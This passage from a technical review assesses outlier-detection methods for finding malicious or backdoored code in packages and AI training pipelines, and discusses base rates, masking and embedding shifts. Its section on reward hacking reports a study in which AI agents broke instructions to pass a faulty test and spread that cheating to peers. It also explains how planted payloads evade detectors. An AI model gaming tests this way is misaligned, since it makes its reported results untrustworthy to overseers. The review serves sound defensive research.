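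Real attacks are scarce, and a researcher who plants attacks knows which functions are malicious and can therefore calculate precision and recall. But the results depend on how the researcher plants the attacks, and several choices in this experiment make it hard to predict performance in practice.

Tsfaty and Fire chose a contamination rate of up to 10% to imitate the number of real injections. Recent searches of the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python packages, have found far lower rates. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identified 113 malicious packages among 64,348 new uploads, or about 0.18%. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day over 37 days among 91,949 packages, or about 0.1%. Both detectors will have missed some, so the true rates are higher, but probably not the 50 or 100 times higher needed to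 reach 10%. Most packages also contain many functions, so the share of malicious functions is probably lower still.

The 95.3% precision in the tuning results should not be read as the precision to expect on real code, because precision can fall sharply when malicious functions are rarer. Suppose the tuning results came from 10,000 functions, of which 1,000 were malicious. A recall of 63.7% would mean 637 hits, and a precision of 95.3% would mean about 31 false alarms. If only 20 of the 10,000 functions were malicious, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the detector would catch about 13 of them and raise about 35 false alarms, for a precision of about 27%. Those rates may not stay the same for a detector that learns what is normal from the data it searches.

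The location of the payloads is also unusual. *CHASE* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for examining Python packages, cites a finding that 87.6% of malicious packages run their payload when the user installs or imports them. Gao, Sun and colleagues say that attackers tend to put malicious code outside any function, at the top level of a file. The Discord token thief itself came from the initialisation code of a fake package, where it went unnoticed for seven months. A detector that reads only functions would miss top-level code. Training scripts often have a lot of it, so a detector for them would need to treat it as a separate unit.

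Even among functions, the method covered only those that share a name with many others. About 89% of CodeSearchNet fell outside the 100 names, and Tsfaty and Fire acknowledge that MSDT may not work on rare functions. They suggest comparing a rare function with similar functions instead of functions with the same name, but did not test this. The limitation is serious for training code, because a project's own loss function or data filter may have a name that few other projects use.

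The experiment also had no control for harmless changes. Every altered function contained malicious code, so the results cannot show whether the detector responds to malice or to any unexpected lines. A researcher could test this by inserting harmless code of the same length, such as a few lines that save results to a file, into an equal number of functions. If the detector flagged those just as often, it would still be useful for finding insertions, but it would have a much higher false positive rate on code that programmers are still changing. The two harmless multiplication functions suggest this is a real risk.

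The high contamination rate and the reuse of familiar payloads probably make the detector look better than it is. But if copies of the long script kept one another from being flagged, the experiment underestimates how well DBSCAN would find a single copy. The low scores for the plain script are therefore weak evidence that long payloads are hard to detect.

### Clustering installation scripts

Searching for unknown attacks avoids many of the difficulties that come with planted ones. In *A Needle is an Outlier in a Haystack*, Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023) built MPHunter to detect unknown attacks in new PyPI packages. It compares whole installation scripts, which run when a user installs a package, and does not use function names.

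Like MSDT, MPHunter relies on the assumption that malicious code is rare and different from benign code. Liang and colleagues observe that benign installation scripts often form clusters. MPHunter clusters the scripts and picks out those that fit no cluster. It then ranks these outliers by how far they are from normal scripts and how close they are to known malicious ones.

Liang and colleagues ran MPHunter on 31,329 packages uploaded to PyPI over two months. They found 60 previously unreported malicious packages, and PyPI's administrators confirmed all of them. These made up about 0.19% of the packages, so the method worked at a realistic contamination rate. According to a manual check, MPHunter caught every potentially malicious installation script in the packages they analysed, a recall of 100%.

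This is stronger evidence than MSDT's that outlier analysis can find real attacks, because the attackers wrote and placed the code themselves and the researchers did not know beforehand which packages were malicious. But the recall figure covers only installation scripts, so a package whose payload runs on import, or when the user calls a particular function, could go undetected without lowering recall.

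MPHunter is also not a pure outlier detector, because its ranking depends partly on similarity to known malicious scripts. Liang and colleagues describe it as needing no explicit prior knowledge, meaning hand-written rules and patterns of malicious code, but it does need examples. A new attack that resembles no earlier one could still be an outlier, but it would probably rank lower than a familiar one. There is no comparable stock of real examples of backdoors in training code, so a reviewer would have to do without the similarity criterion.

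Installation scripts are a favourable case as well. Most of them do one routine job, which is to give the package's name, version and requirements to the installer. *CHASE* includes an example from a malicious package in which the script starts a hidden command just before these routine details. Such a command has little to do with the rest of the file, and few honest scripts contain anything like it. In MSDT's terms, an installation script is closer to `get` than to `run`. (A function named `install`, which does the actual work of setting up an application, is a different thing.)

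Nobody has measured how well the method works on the main script of a training run or on the more standard parts of a pipeline. It would probably do worse on the main script, which differs from project to project as `run` and `main` do. Results like MPHunter's seem most plausible for functions that save a checkpoint or compute a common measure of accuracy, because these have a narrow job and many published versions.

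### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of MSDT or repeated the experiment with an embedding model from 2025 or 2026. Tsfaty and Fire proposed trying other models, including CodeBERT, a transformer trained on both code and ordinary language. Their university's record of the article lists only five citations in the Scopus database. Gao, Sun and colleagues compared their detector with six others, but did not include MSDT or MPHunter. MSDT's code and data are public, so replacing code2seq with a current embedder would take fairly little work.

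*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites a 2026 journal article on detecting malicious PyPI and NPM packages by clustering their installation scripts. NPM is the main repository for JavaScript.

The closest newer test of planted functions is a case study in *OCEAN* (2024), which presents a model for recognising who wrote a piece of code. The model gives functions by the same author similar vectors, so an outsider's function should lie far from the rest of a project. The researchers added one malicious function to OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login, between versions 9.7 and 9.8. They had ChatGPT rewrite the malicious code beforehand to limit their own influence on its style.

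The researchers converted compiled programs back into approximate source code. The old version had 1,293 functions. In the new version, 406 functions were new or changed, including the planted malicious function. The researchers excluded those with fewer than 50 machine instructions, which left 137. They then measured the distance from each of these to the nearest function in the old version (the kNN score with k = 1). Only the malicious function exceeded their threshold.

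This design avoids several of MSDT's problems. There was only one malicious function, so no copies could make it look normal. The reference set was the project's own earlier code, so a function could be checked without others of the same name. The benign functions were changes from a real update, so they served as the control that MSDT lacked.

A single detection gives little information about recall. The absence of false alarms is more informative, but with only 136 benign functions, it is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%. A 2% rate would produce several false alarms in an update with a few hundred changed functions. The malicious code was also a complete new function by an outside author. The case study did not test smaller changes, such as two altered lines inside an existing function, which would leave most of the original author's code in place.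 The detector also could not have found a short malicious function, because the length limit excluded 269 of the 406 new or changed functions before the comparison began.

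## How does the share of malicious functions change the result?

When malicious functions make up a small share of the code, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true detections. As that share rises, false alarms matter less, but the detector may begin to classify malicious functions as normal.

### Two malicious functions in 20,000

Suppose that a code base has 20,000 functions, 2 of them malicious, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 1.8 of the malicious functions and about 200 of the 19,998 benign ones, so fewer than one flagged function in a hundred is malicious. With recall r, false positive rate f and contamination rate ε, the share of flagged functions that are malicious is

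precision = rε / (rε + f(1 − ε))

The table keeps r at 90% and f at 1% and changes only the number of malicious functions.

| Malicious functions | Contamination rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 1,800 | 180 | 91% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 198 | 48% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 200 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |

The top row uses the highest rate at which Tsfaty and Fire planted payloads. In the bottom row, hits would equal false alarms only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 benign functions. Perfect recall would add only 0.2 hits.

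Such a low false positive rate is also hard to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign functions, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. To confirm a rate of 0.009%, a researcher would need about 33,000 benign functions without a false alarm, while the OpenSSH case study had 136 benign functions.

Two hundred false alarms may still be acceptable in a one-off audit. At five minutes per function, reading them takes about 17 hours, far less than reading all 20,000 functions, but few teams would do this every day. Checking only the functions that change in each update reduces the work. At the same false alarm rate, 100 changed functions produce about one false alarm. However, this approach cannot find a payload that was in the code from the start.

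### A test at one in 10,000

*Leveraging Code Cohesion Analysis to Identify Source Code Supply Chain Attacks* (Reuben, Mendel and colleagues, 2025) measures how precision changes as malicious functions become rarer. The paper's detector hides a function's name and has a language model guess it from the body. The name should be easy to guess when the function does one job, and harder to guess when the body contains unrelated malicious lines.

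The model, a version of CodeBERT trained on C++, fills in names of one to eight tokens. If it gives the tokens of an n-token name the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its confidence is their harmonic mean:

C(n) = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

A single low-probability token is enough to make the confidence low. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.5. The function's cohesion score is the highest confidence over the eight lengths, and the detector checks whether this score drops from one version of the function to the next.

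High scores can fall further than low ones, so Reuben and colleagues also standardised the drops. For example, a fall from 0.73 to 0.62 is a drop of 0.11. Functions with similar starting scores drop by 0.057 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.054, so this drop is about one standard deviation larger than average. The method is a form of outlier analysis because it compares each change with ordinary changes to similar functions, although it does not measure distances between embeddings.

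The ordinary changes were 425,290 pairs of consecutive versions from 369 open-source C++ projects. MSDT lacked this control for harmless edits. For the malicious changes, Reuben and colleagues inserted one of nine payloads at the beginning, middle or end of a function. The payloads averaged about 6 lines and the functions about 15. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of three ratios of malicious to benign functions and checked the 100 highest-ranked functions each time. The table gives the best precision at 100 that any version of the score achieved. "High-cohesion" functions are those with a score above 0.5, about 63% of the total.

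| Malicious to benign | High-cohesion functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 100% | 3.41% |
| 1:1,000 | 36.41% | 0.35% |
| 1:10,000 | 12.47% (adjusted) | 0.08% (adjusted) |

The bottom row gives an adjusted precision. At 1:10,000, there were only 30 malicious high-cohesion functions, so even a perfect ranking could reach a precision of only 30% in the top 100. Reuben and colleagues therefore divided the measured precision by 30%. The resulting 12.47% is the same as the recall, the share of the 30 malicious functions that appeared in the top 100. That is about 4 functions, and the other 96 or so were false alarms.

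Four hits in 100 is still far better than chance, since only about one in a hundred random lists of that length would contain a malicious function. Reuben and colleagues say the method reduces review effort by three orders of magnitude. That fits the adjusted figure, but with the unadjusted precision of 3.7%, the gain is about 370-fold. When applied to all functions, the method is close to useless at this ratio. With 47 malicious functions, 0.08% amounts to one hit in about 27 simulations.

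The 100% in the top row means that all of the detector's top 100 functions were malicious. Those 100 were only 3.3% of the 3,030 malicious functions at that ratio.

Precision falls so quickly because ordinary edits can also make a function's name much harder to guess. In high-cohesion functions, a payload at the beginning lowered the score by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.021 for an ordinary change. But the standard deviations were 0.207 and 0.112, so the distributions overlap heavily. When there are 10,000 ordinary changes for every malicious one, the few ordinary changes that cause extreme drops still outnumber the attacks.

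Without standardisation, precision at 1:100 was 82.21% on high-cohesion functions and 1.41% on all functions, a suspiciously large gap. A score can drop by more than 0.5 only if it starts above 0.5, so the largest drops in the whole collection should come mostly from high-cohesion functions, and the two lists of 100 should be much alike. Reuben and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have selected the high-cohesion functions in some other way for this test, so the exact figures for the high-cohesion functions deserve some caution.

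The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the payload was the only change in each malicious pair, whereas a real attacker could add it as part of a larger legitimate edit. Reuben and colleagues found no concrete evidence of real attacks in the 369 projects, so they had none to compare with the planted ones. If the result holds for training code, it should hold best for functions with one clear job and a predictable name, such as those that save a checkpoint.

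### When malicious functions hide one another

If malicious functions are numerous enough, they affect the detector's estimate of what is normal. This leads to two errors, which *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines by the effect of deleting a point. In masking, an outlier becomes detectable only after another outlier is deleted. In swamping, an ordinary point looks like an outlier until a true outlier is deleted.

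A single coordinate is enough to produce both. Suppose eight benign functions have the values 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and each copy of a malicious function has the value 20.

| Malicious copies | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of each copy from the mean, in standard deviations | Distance of the benign function at 8 from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 1.22 | – | 2.00 |
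| 1 | 11.11 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 12.00 | 4.15 | 1.93 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 12.73 | 4.57 | 1.59 | 4.73 |

A detector that flags everything more than two standard deviations from the mean catches a single malicious function but misses both when there are two. Each copy pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so each masks the other. A detector that instead flags everything more than 4 units from the mean catches the malicious functions in every row, but with three copies it also flags the benign function at 8, an error called swamping.

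Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness on data with many dimensions. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019) explains that a cluster of outliers can skew the estimated mean and covariance towards itself until its members no longer look distant. In simulations, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that masking was worse when the outliers were densely clustered.

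*Outlier Detection with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2024) lists the usual remedies, which include replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. In the last row of the table, the median is 11 and the median distance from it is 2. The malicious copies are 4.5 times that distance from the median, and no benign function is more than 1.5 times that distance away, so the detector separates them easily. This method works as long as benign functions are a clear majority.

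Clustering methods can fail much more abruptly. With min_samples at 10, if nine malicious functions are nearly identical to each other but far from everything else, DBSCAN treats them as noise and flags them all. If the attacker adds a tenth, the ten form their own cluster and DBSCAN flags none of them.

The other neighbour-based rules have similar limits. In kNN with k = 5, a function with five near-identical copies gets a score close to zero, because its fifth-nearest neighbour is a copy. LOF gives it a normal score of about 1. A reviewer could increase k or min_samples, but then small groups of legitimate functions also start to look anomalous.

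In *ADBench* (2022), Han and colleagues copied the anomalies in a collection of tabular datasets up to six times, in both the training and the test data. With six copies, the AUROC of detectors that use no labels fell by a median of 16.43%, while the AUROC of detectors trained on labelled examples barely changed. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing share of anomalies, which makes the data more balanced. *Sobolev Space Regularised Pre Density Models* (2023) adds a second reason, that an anomaly's nearest neighbours are now other anomalies.

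For code, the second reason probably matters more. Six copies in a code base of 20,000 functions make up only 0.03% of it, but they are enough to make kNN with k = 5 miss them. A low share of malicious functions therefore doesn't prevent masking if those functions are close together. Repetition doesn't hurt every method, though, since spectral signatures need enough poisoned examples to leave a trace.

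### How much contamination hurts

Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, added attacks to the supposedly clean network traffic from which detectors learned what is normal. They kept the mix of normal and malicious traffic in the test data the same throughout and averaged the results over 20 runs. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

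F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On an old dataset called KDDCUP, the worst-affected detector was DAGMM, which fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the data. Its F1 fell from 93.8% with clean training data to 76.3% at 5% contamination, 59.1% at 8% and 40.7% at 12%. The table compares DAGMM with some of the other detectors and includes results on a newer dataset.

| Detector | KDDCUP, clean | KDDCUP, 12% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12% |
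|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 93.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% | 15.9% |
| Autoencoder | 93.8% | 69.9% | 60.2% | 23.4% |
| NeuTraLAD | 93.7% | 81.7% | 61.7% | 24.8% |
| DUAD | 96.8% | 91.3% | 57.3% | 43.3% |
| DSEBM | 96.7% | 92.5% | 32.9% | 31.8% |

On KDDCUP, the damage depends heavily on the detector. DAGMM's recall fell from 96.7% to 39.3% and its precision from 91.2% to 42.8%, as expected if malicious traffic both hid other attacks and made normal traffic look like attacks. DSEBM still caught about 99% of the attacks, but its precision fell. DUAD repeatedly clusters its training data and keeps the groups with little variation, which seems to remove some of the attacks.

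On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, DUAD's score falls by 14 points and the plain autoencoder's by 37. DSEBM's falls by only about one, but it was already low. Nkashama and colleagues attribute the decline to attacks that resemble normal traffic, which are harder to remove from the training data. Functions with a small payload are probably more like the attacks in this dataset than those in KDDCUP, which are mostly easy to tell apart from normal traffic. However, a reviewer should expect far less than 12% contamination in most code, and even 5% would be unusual.

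A wrong estimate of the contamination rate seems to do less harm than contamination itself. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave three simple detectors incorrect rates on six datasets. Contrary to their expectation, accuracy mostly did not fall as the stated rate moved away from the true one, and in some cases it improved.

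These findings are compatible because the first experiment changed the data, while the second changed only a setting. In common implementations of isolation forest and LOF, two of the three detectors, the rate entered by the user changes the threshold but not the scores. A reviewer who reads the 50 highest-scoring functions would therefore see the same 50 at any rate.

Even so, the result is weak evidence that the estimate doesn't matter for code. Masakuna and colleagues measured only accuracy, on test sets with similar numbers of normal and anomalous items. When nearly every function is benign, a threshold that is slightly too low can produce hundreds of false alarms. Accuracy did fall as expected for all three detectors on credit card fraud, which is rare in practice and so perhaps the closest of the six datasets to malicious code.

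### Cleaning the reference set

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to remove anomalies from the reference data or limit their influence. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the anomalies.

Bopeto, the method in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, does not need an estimate of the contamination rate. It trains an autoencoder for ten rounds and records how the similarity between each item and its reconstruction changes each round. It then deletes items with unusual fluctuations before training the detector on the remaining data. This raised F1 by 11.2% on average. Bopeto relies on anomalies fluctuating in ways that few normal items do, and it stops working well when contamination is high.

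Bopeto also deletes items from data that contain no anomalies, although it kept at least 90% of the normal items in the experiments. In a code base, the deleted items would probably include rare but legitimate functions, which the detector would then score as even more unusual.

*Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares items with many small random samples of the data instead of the full set. This could help when malicious functions are near-identical copies of each other, because a small sample often leaves out the other copies. Suppose there are ten copies and each sample contains 5% of the code base. For any one copy, the chance that a sample includes none of the other nine is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so in most samples it has no close neighbours and stands out. With 300 copies, nearly every sample would contain at least one other copy, and the advantage would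 disappear.

This method reached an AUROC of 99.16% on photographs of industrial products even when the noise ratio in the training data was 40%. This is much better than the results for network traffic, and it shows that a detector can work well despite high contamination. But product defects can differ a lot from one another, whereas copies of a payload may be similar, so it is far from certain that the method would work as well on code.

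*Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared 14 methods on 57 datasets with anomalies left in the training data, and an older statistical method, the minimum covariance determinant, had the best AUROC. This method calculates the mean and covariance for Mahalanobis distance from the most compact subset of the data, so outliers have less influence. On code embeddings, it would need shortened vectors for the same reason as ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

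Two other methods need information from outside the contaminated data. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) uses a few labelled anomalies, which for training code would have to be planted examples, at least at first. EPHAD, the method in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, leaves the detector as it is and corrects its results:

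corrected normality score = s(x) + T(x)/β

Here s(x) is the detector's score for how normal x is, T(x) is separate evidence that x is normal, and β controls the weight of that evidence. The correction brings the detector closer to the true distribution of normal items only if the evidence favours those items strongly enough on average. For code, T(x) could be high when a function matches a release that trusted reviewers have checked. Evidence from the contaminated code base would be less useful, because copies of a payload could distort it too.

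### Gradual changes to what counts as normal

A detector that keeps learning adds the functions it accepts to its reference set, so an attacker might try to shift its estimate of normal over time. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the worst case for a detector that stores the mean of its data and flags anything beyond a fixed radius. If an attacker controls a share ν of the incoming data, the expected shift of the mean, measured in radii, is at most

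ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. At 5%, this is about 0.05 radii. To shift the mean by a full radius, the attacker would have to supply at least half of the incoming data.

This simple bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting all benign items. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a detector that rejects benign items outside its radius but returns to a safe earlier state if its false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound is then slightly higher, at about 0.06 radii when ν is 5% and α is 1%.

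If an attacker controls all the incoming data, there is no fixed limit on how far they can shift the detector. For a detector that starts with n items and never discards any, i malicious items can cause a shift of at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If the detector keeps only n items at a time, the worst-case shift is i/n radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii would take at least 19,000 malicious items if the detector keeps everything, but as few as 3,000 if it discards old items. Discarding old code helps a detector adapt to legitimate changes, but also makes it easier to shift.

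These bounds are reassuring for a large project in which no contributor writes a big share of the functions, but they apply to detectors based on a mean, not to those based on nearest neighbours. If one malicious function enters the reference set of a kNN detector with k = 1, the next copy of it has a close neighbour and looks normal.

### When malicious code would not be rare

Attackers often reuse their code. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) reports that 157 of the 174 malicious packages in the catalogue that supplied MSDT's payloads belong to groups that share malicious code or are linked by dependencies. The largest group has 36 packages, but half of the groups have three or fewer. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) sorted a larger collection into 116 groups of similar packages, averaging about 30 packages each.

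Groups of 30 could easily form their own clusters in DBSCAN with min_samples at 10. But these collections cover long periods, and recent uploads would contain fewer copies at once. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) found that the largest campaign among daily uploads had 12 packages on NPM and 4 on PyPI. With the same setting, the 12 NPM packages could form a cluster and be missed, while the 4 PyPI packages would be too few to form their own cluster and could be flagged as outliers.

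Repetition can also help a reviewer who has found one copy of a malicious function to find the others. *Supporting the Detection of Software Supply Chain Attacks through Unsupervised Signature Generation* (2020) describes a search for code shared by known malicious packages, which led to the removal of six more packages from NPM.

Attackers also copy harmless code. Park, Han and Woo (2026), in *Uncovering Similar but Different Packages in PyPI and Potential Security Threats*, found that 186 known malicious packages were copies of popular ones with malicious additions, and 125 of these had a similarity score of at least 90%. In one case, the attacker left 144 of the original 146 files unchanged. A detector that compares whole packages would place such a copy beside the original, so the copy would not be an outlier. Park and colleagues instead looked for packages suspiciously similar to popular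 ones, examined the differences, and found seven previously unknown malicious packages.

The contamination rate also depends on whether packages, files or functions are compared. The package in that example is malicious, but only 2 of its 146 files differ from the original, and the share of altered functions is probably smaller still. The base-rate problem would therefore affect a search by function even in a package that is certainly malicious.

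A compromised template could make a malicious function more common than harmless versions. Suppose that 200 research projects start from the same template and that someone has tampered with its data-loading function. If a reviewer compares data-loading functions across the projects, one that wrote its own harmless version may look like the outlier. Comparing the function with a version from before the attack would avoid this. If the projects import the function from a shared package instead of copying it, there is only one malicious function to find. The effect of a compromised template is a prediction based on how the scoring rules work. No published experiment appears to have tested it on training code.

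AI agents could also make a fault common if many of them write code for the same project. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads among them. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the instructions. They cheated 94% of the time when their shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

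Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to read six neighbours' code, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At 30% of submissions, cheating would hardly be rare enough for outlier detection, and some of the remedies above would work poorly.

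The experiments concern cheating on tests, not backdoors, and they do not show that agents would copy deliberately malicious code. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The cheating agents in the first experiment wrote their own code instead of copying a teammate's. If a common fault took many different forms, the functions containing it might not form a tight cluster, and a detector could still find some of them.

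## Does a malicious change move a function's embedding?

A rare malicious function still escapes an outlier detector if its vector lies among those of benign functions. Suppose an attacker changes a benign function, and its vector moves from x to x′. In a kNN detector with a fixed reference set, the outlier score s can change by no more than the distance between the two vectors:

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ d(x, x′)

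Moving an embedding by some distance changes its distance to any other embedding by at most that amount. Outlier scores based on these distances already vary among benign functions. If a malicious change moves a function's embedding by much less than those scores vary, a function from the middle of the ranking stays near the middle.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how far a malicious change to training code moves a function's embedding. Researchers have measured this distance for security patches and harmless rewrites, and there is related evidence on small bugs.

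### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A security patch is a useful stand-in for an attack because undoing it restores the vulnerability, and the distance between the two versions is the same in either direction. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) compared 3,789 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, with their patched versions. It used five models with 125 to 770 million parameters and averaged each function's token vectors to get its embedding. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

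| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.9988 | 0.9998 | 0.0036 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.9970 | 0.9995 | 0.0087 |
| CodeT5-770M | 0.9867 | 0.9979 | 0.0228 |
| CodeT5-base | 0.9834 | 0.9978 | 0.0396 |
| UniXcoder | 0.9767 | 0.9929 | 0.0442 |

The medians are higher than the means, so a typical patch moves the vector even less than the averages suggest.

Developers usually fix a problem in a function by changing only the condition that caused it. In one of Farhad and Dass's examples, the old code calls a function to check that a version number is at least some value, and the new code tests whether a stored field equals it. The two syntax trees have 74 and 75 nodes and differ by about ten small edits. A single comparison may decide whether a program accepts an input or reads past the end of a block of memory, but an embedding that averages over all the tokens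 mostly reflects the code around that comparison.

Whether a similarity of 0.98 is high depends on how similar unrelated programs are. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, paired programs in 11 languages at random. Even in the layer where each model's vectors were most spread out, the average similarity was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. A drop from 1 to 0.98 is therefore about 8% of the way to the average for random pairs in CodeLlama, and a third of the way in StarEncoder.

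The similarities are so high because all the vectors share a large common component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Diera and his co-authors subtract the average before comparing programs. Subtracting the average doesn't affect a detector that uses straight-line distances, because those stay the same.

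Farhad and Dass give no baseline for unrelated functions, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the vulnerable functions a detector would miss. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) examined the spread of benign functions more directly by plotting vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions from four datasets. Neither CodeBERT nor a graph-based embedding produced well-separated clusters, although CodeBERT did somewhat better on one dataset. The plots are two-dimensional and could hide some separation, but they give little reason to expect vulnerable functions to be separate from non-vulnerable ones.

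### Which harmless rewrites move the vector

How far an edit moves a function's embedding depends on the kind of edit as well as its size. Sun and colleagues took 300 short programs in C++, Java and Python and had a language model rewrite them in five ways without changing what they do. They kept 4,500 rewrites that each passed 100 tests, and measured how far each one moved the program's embedding in 14 models. The table gives the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), averaged over the models. The columns show how much of the code changed.

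| Kind of rewrite | Up to a third | One to two thirds | More than two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and branches | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Data and declarations | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| Names, layout and comments | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.106 |
| Division into helper functions | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| Added inert code | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.171 |

Inert code, such as a branch that the program never reaches, has no effect on the result. In all 14 models, adding it moved the function's embedding further than rewriting a similar share of the loops and branches. For the smallest edits, the distance was 1.8 to 3.8 times as large, depending on the model. This is encouraging for detecting payloads that consist of extra lines.

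But adding two lines to a 20-line function would fall in the first column, where inert code moves the embedding about as far (0.034) as changes to names, layout and comments do (0.033). A detector that flagged every function whose embedding moved this far would also flag a lot of routine tidying.

The averages combine models that differ widely. The largest insertions moved the vector by 0.057 in Doubao-Large and by 0.453 in UniXcoder. This doesn't show that UniXcoder would work better in a detector, because its embeddings of benign functions may also lie further apart. Sun and colleagues did not measure that, since they compared each program only with its own rewrites. The programs were also short and self-contained, and a language model's rewrites may differ from programmers' edits.

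### Correct functions and near-identical bugs

An attack usually changes what a function does, so an embedding that reflected behaviour might reveal even a tiny edit. *EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tests how well embeddings separate correct code from nearly identical incorrect code. Its benchmark has 939 Python tasks, each with a description, a correct function and up to four buggy versions. Each buggy version contains one targeted error, such as a wrong comparison or two swapped arguments, and the median edit is a single character. Kapoor and Khan ran all the functions to confirm that the correct ones passed their tests and the buggy ones failed.

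They then used 23 embedding configurations to rank all 4,694 functions by their similarity to each description. The best configuration, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked the correct function in the top ten for every task, but first for only 33.1%. When another function ranked first, it was a buggy version of the correct one 99.4% of the time. Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the correct function first for 99.3% of tasks when all the buggy versions were removed, and for 67.8% when one was left in.

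If each bug were equally likely to raise or lower a function's similarity to the description, independently of the others, the correct version would beat all four buggy ones in 1 case out of 16, or about 6%. The best model's 33.1% is well above this, so its embedding contains some information about correctness. But 16 of the 23 configurations scored between 5% and about 11%, which is close to chance.

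Larger edits were not much easier to detect. The buggy version was at least as similar to the description as the correct one in 43.4% of comparisons with one-character edits and 39.5% with edits spanning more than 20 characters. Kapoor and Khan also combined up to four bugs in the same function and tested these versions with four of the models. On the 371 tasks that allowed a fair comparison, the rate was 49.0% with one bug and 47.6% with four.

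Outlier detection is easier in one respect, because the altered version only needs an unusual embedding and the detector does not have to identify which version is correct. These results also do not measure how far an embedding moves, since a vector can move a long way while staying the same distance from the description. But they suggest that a reviewer should not expect incorrect code to be an outlier just because it is incorrect.

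### A small edit against the benign spread

In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same model, CodeXEmbed, to measure the effect of small edits and the spread of ordinary solutions. They were studying creativity in AI-written programs and wanted a measure of novelty that superficial edits would barely affect. To measure the spread, they compared solutions that three language models wrote for the same 120 tasks.

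| Comparison | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| One variable renamed | 0.0008 |
| Formatting changed | 0.0045 |
| Short comment added | 0.0075 |
| Comments added, from 184 to 801 characters | 0.0333 |
| Two models' solutions to one task, median | 0.0728 |
| Two models' solutions to one task, mean | 0.0813 |
| Two models' solutions to one task, 75th percentile | 0.1000 |

Even comments that more than quadrupled a program's length moved its embedding only about 40% as far as the average distance between two models' solutions. The renaming figure is far below Sun and colleagues' average for names, layout and comments, probably because only one variable was renamed.

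Suppose that a benign function lies 0.0728 from the one other solution in the reference set, and that a payload moves its vector by 0.0075, as much as the short comment. The effect depends on the direction of the move. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance:

1 − cos(u, v) = ½ · ‖u − v‖²

If the payload moves the vector in a direction unrelated to the other solution, the squared distances add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The new cosine distance is then about

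0.0728 + 0.0075 = 0.0803

This is still below the mean distance between two benign solutions. To reach the 75th percentile, the payload would have to move the vector by 0.0272, nearly as much as the long comments did. Even then, a quarter of benign pairs would be further apart.

The best case for the reviewer is a move directly away from the other solution, so that the straight-line distances add up:

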